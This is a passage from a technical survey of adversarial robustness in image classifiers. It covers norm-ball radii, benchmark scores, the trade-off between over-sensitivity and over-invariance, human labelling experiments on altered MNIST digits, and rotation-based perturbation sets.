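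The agreement figures have to average about 50% however good the classifiers are, because the two classifiers always disagree about a picture and exactly one of them matches any given person's choice. The individual figures are all near 50%, so none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to people than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This result is evidence against treating $L_p$ robustness as a sign of human-like categories, though not against the ball as a minimal requirement, because the pictures are far from any ordinary photograph.

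Mangal and colleagues also argue that a formal guarantee needs a formal stand-in for similarity, because nobody can write down what makes two pictures alike in general. A second neural network could measure similarity, but an attacker might fool both it and the classifier, and any certificate that relied on that network would then be unsound. This is a good reason not to base certificates on learned similarity measures, but a weaker reason to choose norm balls, because a range of rotation angles is just as formal. Mangal and colleagues cite work that certifies robustness to geometric changes.

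### Choosing the radius

Researchers have to choose the radius of the norm ball. Requiring the changes to be invisible, or at least to preserve the true label, sets an upper limit. Below that limit, researchers mostly follow convention so that they can compare results. The usual $L_\infty$ radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, or eight and four steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The usual $L_2$ radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

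On CIFAR-10, the $L_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 and the $L_2$ ball of radius 0.5 each contain changes that the other excludes. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ size of about 1.74, which is outside the $L_2$ ball. The $L_2$ ball allows a single value to change by 0.5, about 16 times the $L_\infty$ radius. A higher score in one ball therefore doesn't mean that a classifier is more robust overall.

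Changes of equal size in one norm can still be very different. With an $L_1$ radius of 4, an attacker can turn four values from black to white or change all 3,072 by about a third of a brightness step. Shirian and colleagues kept the $L_1$ radius fixed and also limited how much any single value could change. In 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary classifier, they found limits of 32/255 or lower at which the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change to any one value fell by a median of 80%. An $L_1$ score alone therefore does not show whether a classifier fails on a few conspicuous dots, on a faint pattern over much of the picture, or on both.

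A larger radius also lowers accuracy. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at five radii and tested each version at all five. The table gives the percentage of pictures each version classified correctly, under a 20-step PGD attack when the test radius is above zero.

| Training radius | Test: 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
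|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

In every column but one, the network trained at the test radius does best. The exception is 4/255, where the network trained at 8/255 is ahead by 0.2 points. Compared with ordinary training, training at 1/255 lowers accuracy on unchanged pictures by 2 points and raises accuracy at that radius by 29 points. Raising the training radius from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers accuracy on unchanged pictures by another 4.4 points and raises accuracy at 8/255 by only 6.5 points.

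The sensible choice of radius therefore depends on how strong the attacks will be, and Hou and Liu observe that people rarely know this in advance. They propose a network that takes the radius as an extra input. It did at least as well as the best fixed-radius network in every column except the first, where it scored 93.9%. Someone still has to set the radius, but can now do so when the network is in use.

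### When the classes lie far apart

The loss of accuracy might be unavoidable if pictures from different classes lay so close together that their balls overlapped. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked for this overlap on four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured the $L_\infty$ distance from each picture to the nearest training picture of a different class and reported the smallest distances, excluding a few duplicate and very noisy pictures.

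| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Every distance between pictures of different classes is more than twice the usual radius. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier must then exist. Suppose all pictures of different classes lie at least $2r$ apart, and let $d_i(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest picture of class $i$. The classifier chooses the class with the smallest $d_i(x)$. A picture of class $y$ starts with $d_y(x) = 0$ and $d_j(x) \geq 2r$ for every other class $j$. An attacker who moves the picture by less than $r$ changes each of these distances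 by less than $r$. Afterwards $d_y$ is below $r$ and every other $d_j$ is above it, so the answer remains $y$.

The distances $d_i$ also change by at most one unit for each unit the picture moves, a property many certificates use. Mangal and colleagues cite a later result that, for any data separated in this way, some function is both accurate and robust, and a simple check on its slope can certify it exactly. They therefore reject the common view that accuracy, robustness and certification must conflict. They consider a well-known theoretical example of such a conflict unrealistic because its classes overlap, so two identical inputs can have different true labels.

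This is a good answer to the claim that the trade-off is inevitable on these benchmarks. But the proof builds its classifier from every picture that could occur in each class, and a learner has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the datasets and not the distributions behind them. They argue that closer pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets, and that high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should therefore be possible.

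Large $L_\infty$ distances are also common. The distance between two photographs is the largest difference among thousands of colour values, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them. If the labels were random, most pairs with different labels would still be far apart. A robust classifier would exist for that sample too, as long as it contained no near-duplicates, but it would be useless on new pictures.

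Learning therefore seems to be the harder problem. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and emphasises the amount of training data. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that the three most robust training methods did much better on training pictures than on test pictures. Adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap, especially for two of the three methods.

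Separation also doesn't show that the true label stays the same inside each ball. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that at a radius of 8/255, the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked pictures, even though that radius is well below 0.106 (27/255), half of the smallest CIFAR-10 distance. An attacker can create pictures that are in no dataset, and the measured distances don't cover those.

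Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy on unchanged inputs is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who stays within the ball, but this holds only if the true label is constant there. They consider this assumption mild and treat it as feasible when the classes are separated. The estimate from Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that it fails often enough to matter at the usual CIFAR-10 radius.

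### Where the scores stand in 2026

As of May 2026, these classifiers were at the top of RobustBench's tables. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes.

| Dataset, norm and radius | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 10.6 |
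| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 32.6 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 18.9 |

Adversarial training has achieved a lot, since an ordinary classifier scores 0% under attack in the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ tests on CIFAR-10 and in the ImageNet test. But the leading ImageNet classifier still misclassifies about 40% of images after changes of at most four brightness steps, and a better attack could only lower its score.

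Progress seems to have slowed, more clearly on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The best listed CIFAR-10 score in the $L_\infty$ test rose from 66.56% in March 2021 to 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. On ImageNet, the top score rose by about 12 points between September 2022 and February 2023, when it reached 59.56%. It has since risen by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 test pictures. The newest entries in all of these tables date from 2024, so unlisted classifiers may have done better since then.

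The gaps in the table are measured against each robust classifier's own accuracy on unchanged pictures, so they don't include the accuracy it lost by becoming robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimates this loss for 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench by comparing their accuracy on unchanged pictures with that of ordinary classifiers. Against an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with $L_\infty$ and 8.5 points on ImageNet. Against the best ordinary classifier of any design, it was 12.0 and 17.9 points. The comparison by design is the better measure of the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary classifiers also differ in other ways, including in some cases the amount of training data.

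Whether a robust classifier appears more or less accurate than an ordinary one can depend on the baseline. The leading robust ImageNet classifier scores 78.6% on unchanged pictures. This is 2 points above the ordinary classifier that RobustBench lists for reference, but 12 points below the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which scores 91.0%. The RobustBench classifier is an older and much smaller network, so the first comparison makes the robust classifier look better than it should.

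Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can recover some of the lost accuracy. One ImageNet entry that does this gets 81.48% of unchanged pictures right, nearly 3 points more than the leader, and its accuracy under attack is 58.50%, 1.2 points less than the leader's.

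## Why distance does not separate harmless changes from label-changing ones

A norm-ball benchmark rewards a classifier for keeping its answer under every small change, including any that turns a 3 into an 8. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made such changes and compared people's answers with those of classifiers. They concluded that no single radius protects a classifier both from changing its answer when the correct label stays the same and from keeping its answer when the correct label changes, and that training against one error can make the other more common.

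### Two opposite errors

Let $x$ be an input that the classifier $f$ labels correctly, and let $x'$ be a changed version within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The classifier is *over-sensitive* if $f(x') \neq f(x)$ although the true label is unchanged, $c(x') = c(x)$, as when faint noise makes it classify a 3 as a 5. It is *over-invariant* if $f(x') = f(x)$ although $c(x') \neq c(x)$, as when it still outputs "3" after someone has redrawn the digit as an 8. For over-invariance, Tramèr and colleagues also require $c(x') \neq \bot$, where $\bot$ is the label of a picture that shows no recognisable class. Smearing a 3 into a grey blur therefore does not count.

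Under their formal definition, any change in the prediction within the radius is an over-sensitive error. This assumes that the true label stays the same. When it doesn't, a classifier that correctly switches from "3" to "8" counts as over-sensitive, and is penalized as unfairly as the perfect classifier was near 0 on the line.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced over-invariance without limiting the size of the change. The researchers built an image network that can run backwards. It turns a picture into 1,000 class scores and a long list of other numbers that are not used for classification. They combined one picture's class scores with another's unused numbers and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes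 as the first. The network was about as accurate as ordinary ones, and a gradient-based version of the attack worked on a standard network too. The researchers attributed much of the problem to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but does not reward it for using the rest.

Without a size limit, however, the same picture can be an example of both errors. Suppose a classifier answers "goose" for a picture of a dog. The error is over-invariance if the picture was made by changing a picture of a goose, and over-sensitivity if it was made from a nearly identical picture of the dog. Tramèr and colleagues add that an attack with no size limit is trivial, because any ordinary 8 that the classifier reads as a 3 would count as a changed version of every 3. They therefore limit the size of the change, and they look only at the classifier's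 final answer.

Over-sensitivity is easy to remove by adding over-invariance, and a constant classifier removes it completely. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a more realistic example, a digit classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so an $L_\infty$ change of almost 0.5 rarely affects the result. But the classifier also erases strokes with a brightness of 0.45, which people can see. Adding such strokes to a 1 can turn it into a 4 for a person without changing the black-and-white picture the classifier uses.

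The same paper shows how a nearly perfect classifier can be too insensitive to changes in some inputs and too sensitive to changes in others. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, each on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates. Those ten contribute only about 2% of the squared distance for a typical point, so random test points almost never reveal the fault. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by enlarging the ten ignored coordinates, and the classifier's answer stays the same. An attacker can also change the answer for a point on the outer sphere, while keeping it on that sphere, by shrinking the other 490 coordinates and enlarging the ignored ones to compensate. A test for over-sensitivity alone would find no errors on the inner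 sphere.

### Why no radius works

For an input $x$, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation as

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : c(x+\delta) \notin \{c(x), \bot\}\}$$

Suppose some harmless change to $x$ is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$. If the radius is below $\epsilon^*(x)$, the ball excludes the changed input, and a classifier with perfect robust accuracy may still misclassify it. If the radius is above $\epsilon^*(x)$, the ball contains an input with a different true label, and perfect robust accuracy requires the classifier to misclassify that input.

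In one of their ImageNet photographs, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple has an $L_2$ size of 19, and random noise of the same size is invisible. An $L_2$ ball must contain both changes or neither. In an example from the 2019 paper, the distance is even smaller for the change that alters the label. Replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry has a size of 23.2, while a nearly imperceptible change to the same picture has a size of 24.3. The researchers admit that this case is somewhat ambiguous, because the picture contains a second object. Any dataset with small objects has this problem, since covering a small object takes only a small $L_2$ change.

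The value of $\epsilon^*(x)$ also differs between inputs. In the 2019 experiments, some pairs of digits were much easier to turn into each other than others. A radius small enough for the digit that is easiest to change into another excludes many harmless changes to the other digits. Letting the radius vary between inputs, as Chowdhury and Urner proposed, solves this part of the problem. It does not help with the goldfinch, because the harmless change and the label-changing one start from the same picture and have the same size.

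The dilemma limits what a norm ball can guarantee, but a classifier trained with a small radius may still handle larger harmless changes correctly because it learned about them in some other way. A developer can also test random noise separately. In either case, distance no longer defines which changes are harmless.

### Why a better distance is as hard as the original problem

A natural response is to look for a better distance than an $L_p$ norm. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the true labels if, for every input $x$, every input with the same label is closer to $x$ than every input with a different label:

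$$c(x_1) = c(x) \text{ and } c(x_2) \neq c(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{dist}(x, x_1) < \text{dist}(x, x_2)$$

They then prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example from each class, such as ten pictures of the digits 0 to 9, we can classify a new picture by finding the nearest example and returning its label. If the new picture is a 3, alignment puts the example of a 3 closer than the other nine, so the answer is correct. The same holds for every other digit, so this nearest-neighbour classifier never errs. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us an aligned distance if we set the distance between two inputs to 0 when they have the same label and to 1 when they do not.

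The lemma is correct, but alignment requires much more than robustness to small changes. Every 3, however large, slanted or faint, has to be closer to a given 3 than any 8 is. Ordinary distance fails this condition even in the simple case where numbers from 0 upward are labelled + and numbers below 0 are labelled −. The number 10 has the same label as 0.15 but is much further from it than −0.05 is. Ordinary distance still works well for small changes, because every number less than 0.15 away from 0.15 has the same label. The lemma rules out a single distance that sorts all inputs by class, but local robustness does not need one.

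However, a local rule that has to be right about every small change can be just as demanding. Suppose every input belongs to one of two classes, and we have a rule for deciding whether any two inputs at most $r$ apart have the same label. We can start at an input with a known label and move to any other input in steps no longer than $r$, using the rule at each step to decide whether to switch the label. The final label is always correct, so this local rule also gives us a perfect classifier.

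A certificate needs less than this, only a set that contains no label-changing inputs, even if it leaves out many harmless ones. A very small norm ball is often enough, but the classifier may still be over-sensitive outside it. Imperfect distances can also be useful. If a distance ranks the ten example digits correctly for 99% of pictures, the nearest-neighbour classifier is right on those 99%. But an attacker will look for the other 1%, so a distance that is usually right is better suited to training and testing than to a guarantee.

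### Redrawn digits and the people who judged them

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST to test whether over-invariance occurs in practice, because they considered it the only image dataset on which classifiers were robust at substantial radii. They wrote a program that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes a digit's label. Given an 8, the program rotates training digits of other classes by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, shears them by up to 20% and resizes them by up to 50%. It then picks the result nearest to the 8, which might be a 3.

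For $L_0$, the program next marks the pixels where the two pictures differ by more than half the brightness range and groups them into regions. Often only one region matters, such as the strokes that close the left side of the 8. The program tries every combination of regions and uses an image generator to score how much each result looks like a digit of the new class. This step halves the number of changed pixels. Successful examples changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. For $L_\infty$, the program moves every pixel towards the target digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

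The program made 100 examples for each setting. One of the researchers also changed 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit on the size of the change. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unchanged. A changed digit counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a label other than the original.

| Type of change | Automated | Hand-made |
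|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, about 25 pixels | 55% | not given |
| $L_\infty$, radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| $L_\infty$, radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People all gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unchanged digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on each of the other two.

The 55% may be too high. The same paper reports that people kept the original label on 34 of the 100 $L_0$ examples and reached no consensus on 18, which leaves 48 that people agreed had a new label. The 2019 version gives 48 in its text but 55% in its table, and for $L_\infty$ at 0.3 it gives 14 in the text but 21% in the table. Neither paper explains the difference, but the higher figures may count every digit whose most common label changed, a looser test that both papers use to select digits for the next step. On either count, the program changed the label of many digits.

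The gap between 37% and 88% at radius 0.4 suggests that the program was far from finding the worst changes. At this radius, black pixels can rise to 0.4 and white ones can fall to 0.6, so a person with an image editor can fade old strokes and add clearly visible new ones. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey.

### How classifiers answered

The researchers then ran six classifiers on the automated examples whose labels had changed. The table shows how often each classifier's output matched the new label people gave. "Sparse" is a defence against $L_0$ changes. ABS classifies a digit by how well a learned model of each class can reproduce it, and Binary-ABS does the same with black-and-white pictures. The last two columns show adversarially trained classifiers. An asterisk marks changes that the defence was not designed to resist.

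| Examples | Undefended | Sparse | Binary-ABS | ABS | $L_\infty$ training, 0.3 | $L_2$ training, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 80% | 38% | 47% | 58% | 56%* | 27%* |
| $L_\infty$, 0.3 | 33% | 19%* | 0% | 14% | 0% | 5%* |
| $L_\infty$, 0.4 | 51% | 27%* | 8% | 18% | 16%* | 19%* |

The undefended classifier agreed with people most often in every row. At radius 0.4, Binary-ABS had 60% robust accuracy measured against the original labels, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the label-changing examples.

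These percentages come from small samples. At radius 0.3 there were only 21 such digits, so 33% is seven digits. The classifiers also differ in design, not only in training, and the choice of undefended classifier matters a lot. In the 2019 version, the undefended classifier agreed with people on only 54% of the $L_0$ examples, while all five robust classifiers had the same $L_0$ scores as in 2020. ABS and the $L_\infty$-trained classifier look no worse than that undefended classifier.

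A better test keeps the design fixed and varies only the training radius. Tramèr and colleagues did this for $L_\infty$ radii from 0 to 0.4, and the classifiers agreed with people less often on the label-changing digits as the radius grew. The unwanted invariance also extended to larger changes than the robustness did. A classifier trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it was more over-invariant than an undefended one at 0.3 and beyond.

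Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same effect with a single network design. On 100 hand-made digits released by Tramèr and colleagues, the network's agreement with people was 80.0% after ordinary training and 57.9% after adversarial training at radius 0.3. This supports the claim that adversarial training itself increases over-invariance on MNIST, at least when the radius is large.

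### A correct proof and a wrong answer

One certified classifier provably gives the original label throughout the $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.4 for 87% of the MNIST test digits. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 of their automated examples at that radius, including those whose labels had not changed. It gave the original label on 96% of them and agreed with people on 63%, though the second figure is 60% in the paper's introduction. On the 50 hand-made examples, it agreed with people only 12% of the time.

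The figure of 63% fits the other results better. People gave a new label to 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a classifier that always gave the original label would agree with them on about 63% and 12%, respectively. The researchers compare 12% with chance, since a random guess among ten digits would be right 10% of the time. But the classifier was keeping the original label, almost exactly as it was certified to do, rather than guessing.

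The proof is therefore sound, and it implies the errors. If a classifier must output "3" everywhere in a ball that contains an 8, it must get the 8 wrong. Its robust accuracy is at least 87% under the original-label definition but can be far lower under the true-label definition. Improving the proof would not help, because the perturbation set includes inputs whose true label has changed.

### Why such classifiers do well on ordinary test data

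A classifier can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still score 99% on unchanged digits, partly because MNIST contains only centred, upright, high-contrast digits. The label-changing examples would probably never appear in MNIST, even if it were infinitely large, so they can exist despite the wide gaps between its classes.

But a classifier also needs some feature that predicts the label and survives large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues call such features *overly robust* and describe them with a simple model. A hidden variable $z$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has $d + 2$ features:

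$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} +z & \text{with probability } \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right) \\ -z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad x_3, \ldots, x_{d+2} \sim N\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{d}},\, k\right)$$

The true label is the sign of $x_1$, so it cannot change under an $L_\infty$ perturbation smaller than 1/2. In the real world, $k$ is large and the other features barely help predict the label. With $k = 100$, for example, $x_2$ matches the label only 50.5% of the time. In the model, people who build a dataset discard unusual inputs, which lowers $k$ to $1 + \alpha$ for some small $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $x_2$ matches the label about 95.5% of the time. A small share $\delta$ of the dataset's labels are also wrong.

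Consider the classifier that returns the sign of $x_2$. Since $x_2$ is always $1$ or $-1$, a perturbation of 0.99 cannot change its sign. Apart from the effect of the wrong labels, the classifier's robust accuracy on the dataset is therefore at least $1 - \alpha/2$, or 95% here, at a radius almost twice the largest at which the true labels stay the same. But an attacker can flip the true label by changing $x_1$ by slightly more than 1/2, which does not affect the classifier's answer. Within a radius of 0.99, the attacker can therefore make the classifier wrong about every input.

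The researchers suggest the number of pixels brighter than 1/2 as a real example of such a feature. This number presumably has little to do with whether a handwritten digit is an 8 in general, but it predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST, and $L_\infty$ changes of 0.4 do not destroy it.

The model is also meant to explain over-sensitivity. Each of the features $x_3, \ldots, x_{d+2}$ reveals very little about $z$, but together they reveal more. An attacker who shifts each of them by $2/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.02 when $d$ is 10,000, makes them look exactly like those of the other class. The paper claims that the most accurate classifier on the dataset is vulnerable to changes of about this size. The proof has a gap, because the wrong labels occur at random, so the other features add no information about the label once $x_1$ is known. The sign of $x_1$ alone is therefore the most accurate classifier, and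 it withstands any change below 1/2. The vulnerability does appear if $x_1$ is hard to learn, an alternative the paper mentions in a footnote. This gap does not affect the result about $x_2$, which is the one that matters for over-invariance.

### Data augmentation as a partial remedy

In this model, developers who know that $x_2, \ldots, x_{d+2}$ should not matter can address the problem by randomising those features in the training data, so that the classifier has to rely on $x_1$. Adding altered copies of the training data with the same labels is called *data augmentation*.

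Tramèr and colleagues trained digit classifiers against an attacker that slightly rotated or shifted each digit, then added the worst $L_\infty$ noise it could find. This augmentation made high robust accuracy harder to reach as the noise radius grew, as expected if the larger balls contain digits with the wrong label. On label-changing examples at radius 0.4, the augmented classifiers agreed with people more often than classifiers trained without augmentation. But the augmented classifiers trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended classifier.

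Rauter and colleagues tried the more direct method of including 500 digits altered in ways that change the true label in the training data. They had ten people label these 500 digits. The table shows accuracy on unchanged digits, digits with $L_\infty$ perturbations meant to change the classifier's answer, and digits that people had redrawn to change the true label.

| Training | Unchanged | Answer-changing attack | Label-changing redrawing |
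|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then redrawn digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once is a reasonable compromise, though it is not the best in either of the last two columns. The researchers calculate that it is the best choice if label-changing digits make up between 43% and 90% of the attacks. The method depends on people to decide which changes matter. When the researchers replaced the human labels with those that came with the generating program, further training cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy on unchanged digits to 7.9%. They used only 500 digits for one small network, which is not much evidence that the method would scale.

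### Does the problem disappear at small radii?

One objection is that a radius of 0.4 is far too large, about 13 times the usual $L_\infty$ radius for CIFAR-10. Mangal and colleagues agree that nobody should expect a model's output to stay the same when a visible change alters the input's meaning. If the radius is below $\epsilon^*(x)$ for every input, over-invariance inside the ball is impossible by definition.

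This is a good answer to the certified MNIST example, where the radius was too large. It does not resolve the other half of the dilemma, because a smaller radius leaves more harmless changes outside the ball. It also does not fully account for the experiments with different training radii. Tramèr and colleagues report that even classifiers trained at radii below 0.1 were more over-invariant than undefended ones. However, the label-changing digits in that test had been altered by 0.3 or 0.4, so they lay far outside the training ball, and the errors on them do not contradict any guarantee within it.

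Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested how large a change to a photograph must be to alter what people see. They used adversarially trained networks to perturb ImageNet pictures of animals in nine categories, then showed each result to people for a fifth of a second. At an $L_2$ size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

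A change of size 30 is as large as changing every colour value by about 20 of 255 brightness steps. Random noise of that size does not change what people see. Mixing in a picture of the target category did not change it either, nor did the perturbations that an ordinary network found. This is strong evidence from real photographs that size alone does not separate harmless changes from label-changing ones.

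The study is weaker evidence of danger at the usual radius. With the most effective network, people chose the target category more than 10% of the time only once the perturbations reached a size of about 9, three times the radius of 3 used to train that network. The study also does not show over-invariance. The perturbations were designed to change the networks' answers, and on these pictures the robust networks were more sensitive than people. The change typically had to be about twice as large for people as for a similar robust network.

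Some labels change within the usual radius on CIFAR-10, as the 10% estimate from Bartoldson and colleagues suggests. Of the 10,000 pictures attacked, 2,629 fooled the classifier, and 727 of those no longer showed the original class clearly enough, judging by answers from three members of the research team and GPT-4. In about 280 of the 727 (39%), most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer as the classifier. Removing the 727 raised the classifier's score by nearly 6 points, to 79.5%.

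Such pictures differ from those in which the change is merely visible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people spotted perturbations of 8/255 more than 80% of the time, but most pictures with a visible pattern still show the same object. Bartoldson and colleagues also could not have found over-invariance, because their study only included pictures on which the classifier changed its answer or was wrong from the start. Finding it would require checking the other 7,371 pictures.

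Over-invariance exists on photographs if the changes can be large. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) start with a picture of, say, a goose and change it step by step towards a picture of a terrier. At each step they remove the part of the change that would most quickly alter the classifier's confidence in "goose", and add a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final picture looks like a terrier, but the classifier is still nearly certain that it shows a goose. The method worked on both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, so it does not show that adversarial training is the cause. Because the final picture is almost identical to the original terrier picture, the result could equally count as over-sensitivity.

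*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports a related result for a robust network. Its search started from 120 natural pictures in 12 categories and found very different pictures that activated the unit for the original category just as strongly. This measures invariance in only that unit, and a very different picture can still belong to the same category. Tramèr and colleagues cite some evidence in the other direction, a finding that two pictures with different labels and nearly the same internal representation are hard to find in robust networks but easy to find in ordinary ones.

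None of these studies repeats the MNIST comparison on photographs, which would mean testing an ordinary and a robust classifier against human labels on label-changing pictures inside the training radius. The evidence that adversarial training makes classifiers over-invariant therefore comes mainly from handwritten digits. Much broader evidence supports the claim that distance does not separate harmless changes from label-changing ones.

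The problem becomes practical when developers want robustness at larger radii. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) treats CIFAR-10 changes of 8/255 as harmless (too optimistically, given the later results), changes of 16/255 as sometimes label-changing, and changes of 32/255 as often label-changing. Raising the radius of standard adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures from 81.1% to 64.9%. With another training method, TRADES, the same increase lowered accuracy even under attacks of 16/255, from 19.3% to 10.1%. The paper attributes these drops to conflicting labels, since training still uses the label "frog" for a frog that now looks partly like a deer. This probably contributes, but accuracy also falls as the radius grows from 1/255 to 4/255, where few labels can have changed.

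Their remedy lets the label change inside the ball. For perturbations that are likely to alter what people see, they train the network towards a mixture of two of its own predictions:

$$\alpha f(x) + (1 - \alpha) f(x + \hat\delta)$$

Here $f$ gives probabilities for the classes instead of a single label, $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $\hat\delta$ is a perturbation at least as large as the one in training. If the larger perturbation makes the network predict "deer" for the frog, the target moves partway towards "deer". The method beat earlier ones at both 8/255 and 16/255. But it uses the network's own predictions in place of human judgement, so it needs a fairly good classifier to decide which changes should alter the label. The lemma has the same circularity, although an approximate answer is enough to improve training.

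## Permitted changes written as a list of transformations

A distance cannot tell faint noise from a new pen stroke, but we can name the changes that a classifier should ignore. We might require the same answer whenever someone rotates a picture by at most 30 degrees or shifts it by at most three pixels. The perturbation set then contains everything these operations can produce within their limits:

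$$U(x) = \{T(x, \theta) : \theta \in \Theta\}$$

Here $T$ is the operation, $\theta$ is its settings, such as an angle, and $\Theta$ is the permitted range of settings. An attacker who can rotate and shift a CIFAR-10 photograph chooses three numbers (an angle and two shifts), whereas an attacker limited to a norm ball can change all 3,072 colour values.

Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, use an even more general form, a set of pairs $(x, x')$ that agree in some respect. A norm ball corresponds to all pairs at most $\epsilon$ apart. For road signs, they propose pairs with the same shape, because a sign that is no longer octagonal is arguably no longer a stop sign. Their classifier first identifies the shape, using laser measurements in one experiment, and then chooses only among the signs that share it. Stickers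 that make a camera-based classifier mistake a stop sign for a round speed limit sign therefore fail, unless the attacker can also distort the laser measurements. The rule works only for road signs, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress that such rules depend on the task.

### A 6 turned upside down

Rotations form a *group*, which means that combining two rotations or undoing one always gives another rotation. Full invariance under this group requires the classifier to give the same answer at every angle. That makes sense for cells under a microscope, which have no right way up, but a 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9. A digit classifier should therefore ignore only rotations within a limited range of angles.

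A limited range of rotations, such as those up to 30 degrees, is not a group, since two rotations of 30 degrees make one of 60. This causes problems if a classifier must ignore these rotations on every possible picture. If it must give the same answer for any two pictures that differ by a 10-degree rotation, then a 6 must get the same label as a 6 turned by 10 degrees, which must get the same label as a 6 turned by 20 degrees, and so on. After 18 steps, the 6 has become a 9 with the label "6". To tell the two digits apart, the classifier has to change its answer at some angle, which does no harm if the pictures it receives are never near that angle.

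In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) group the pictures that actually occur into *transformation sets*. One set might contain every version of a particular handwritten 6 tilted by up to 30 degrees either way. No picture belongs to two sets, so requiring the same answer within each set never creates a chain from a 6 to a 9.

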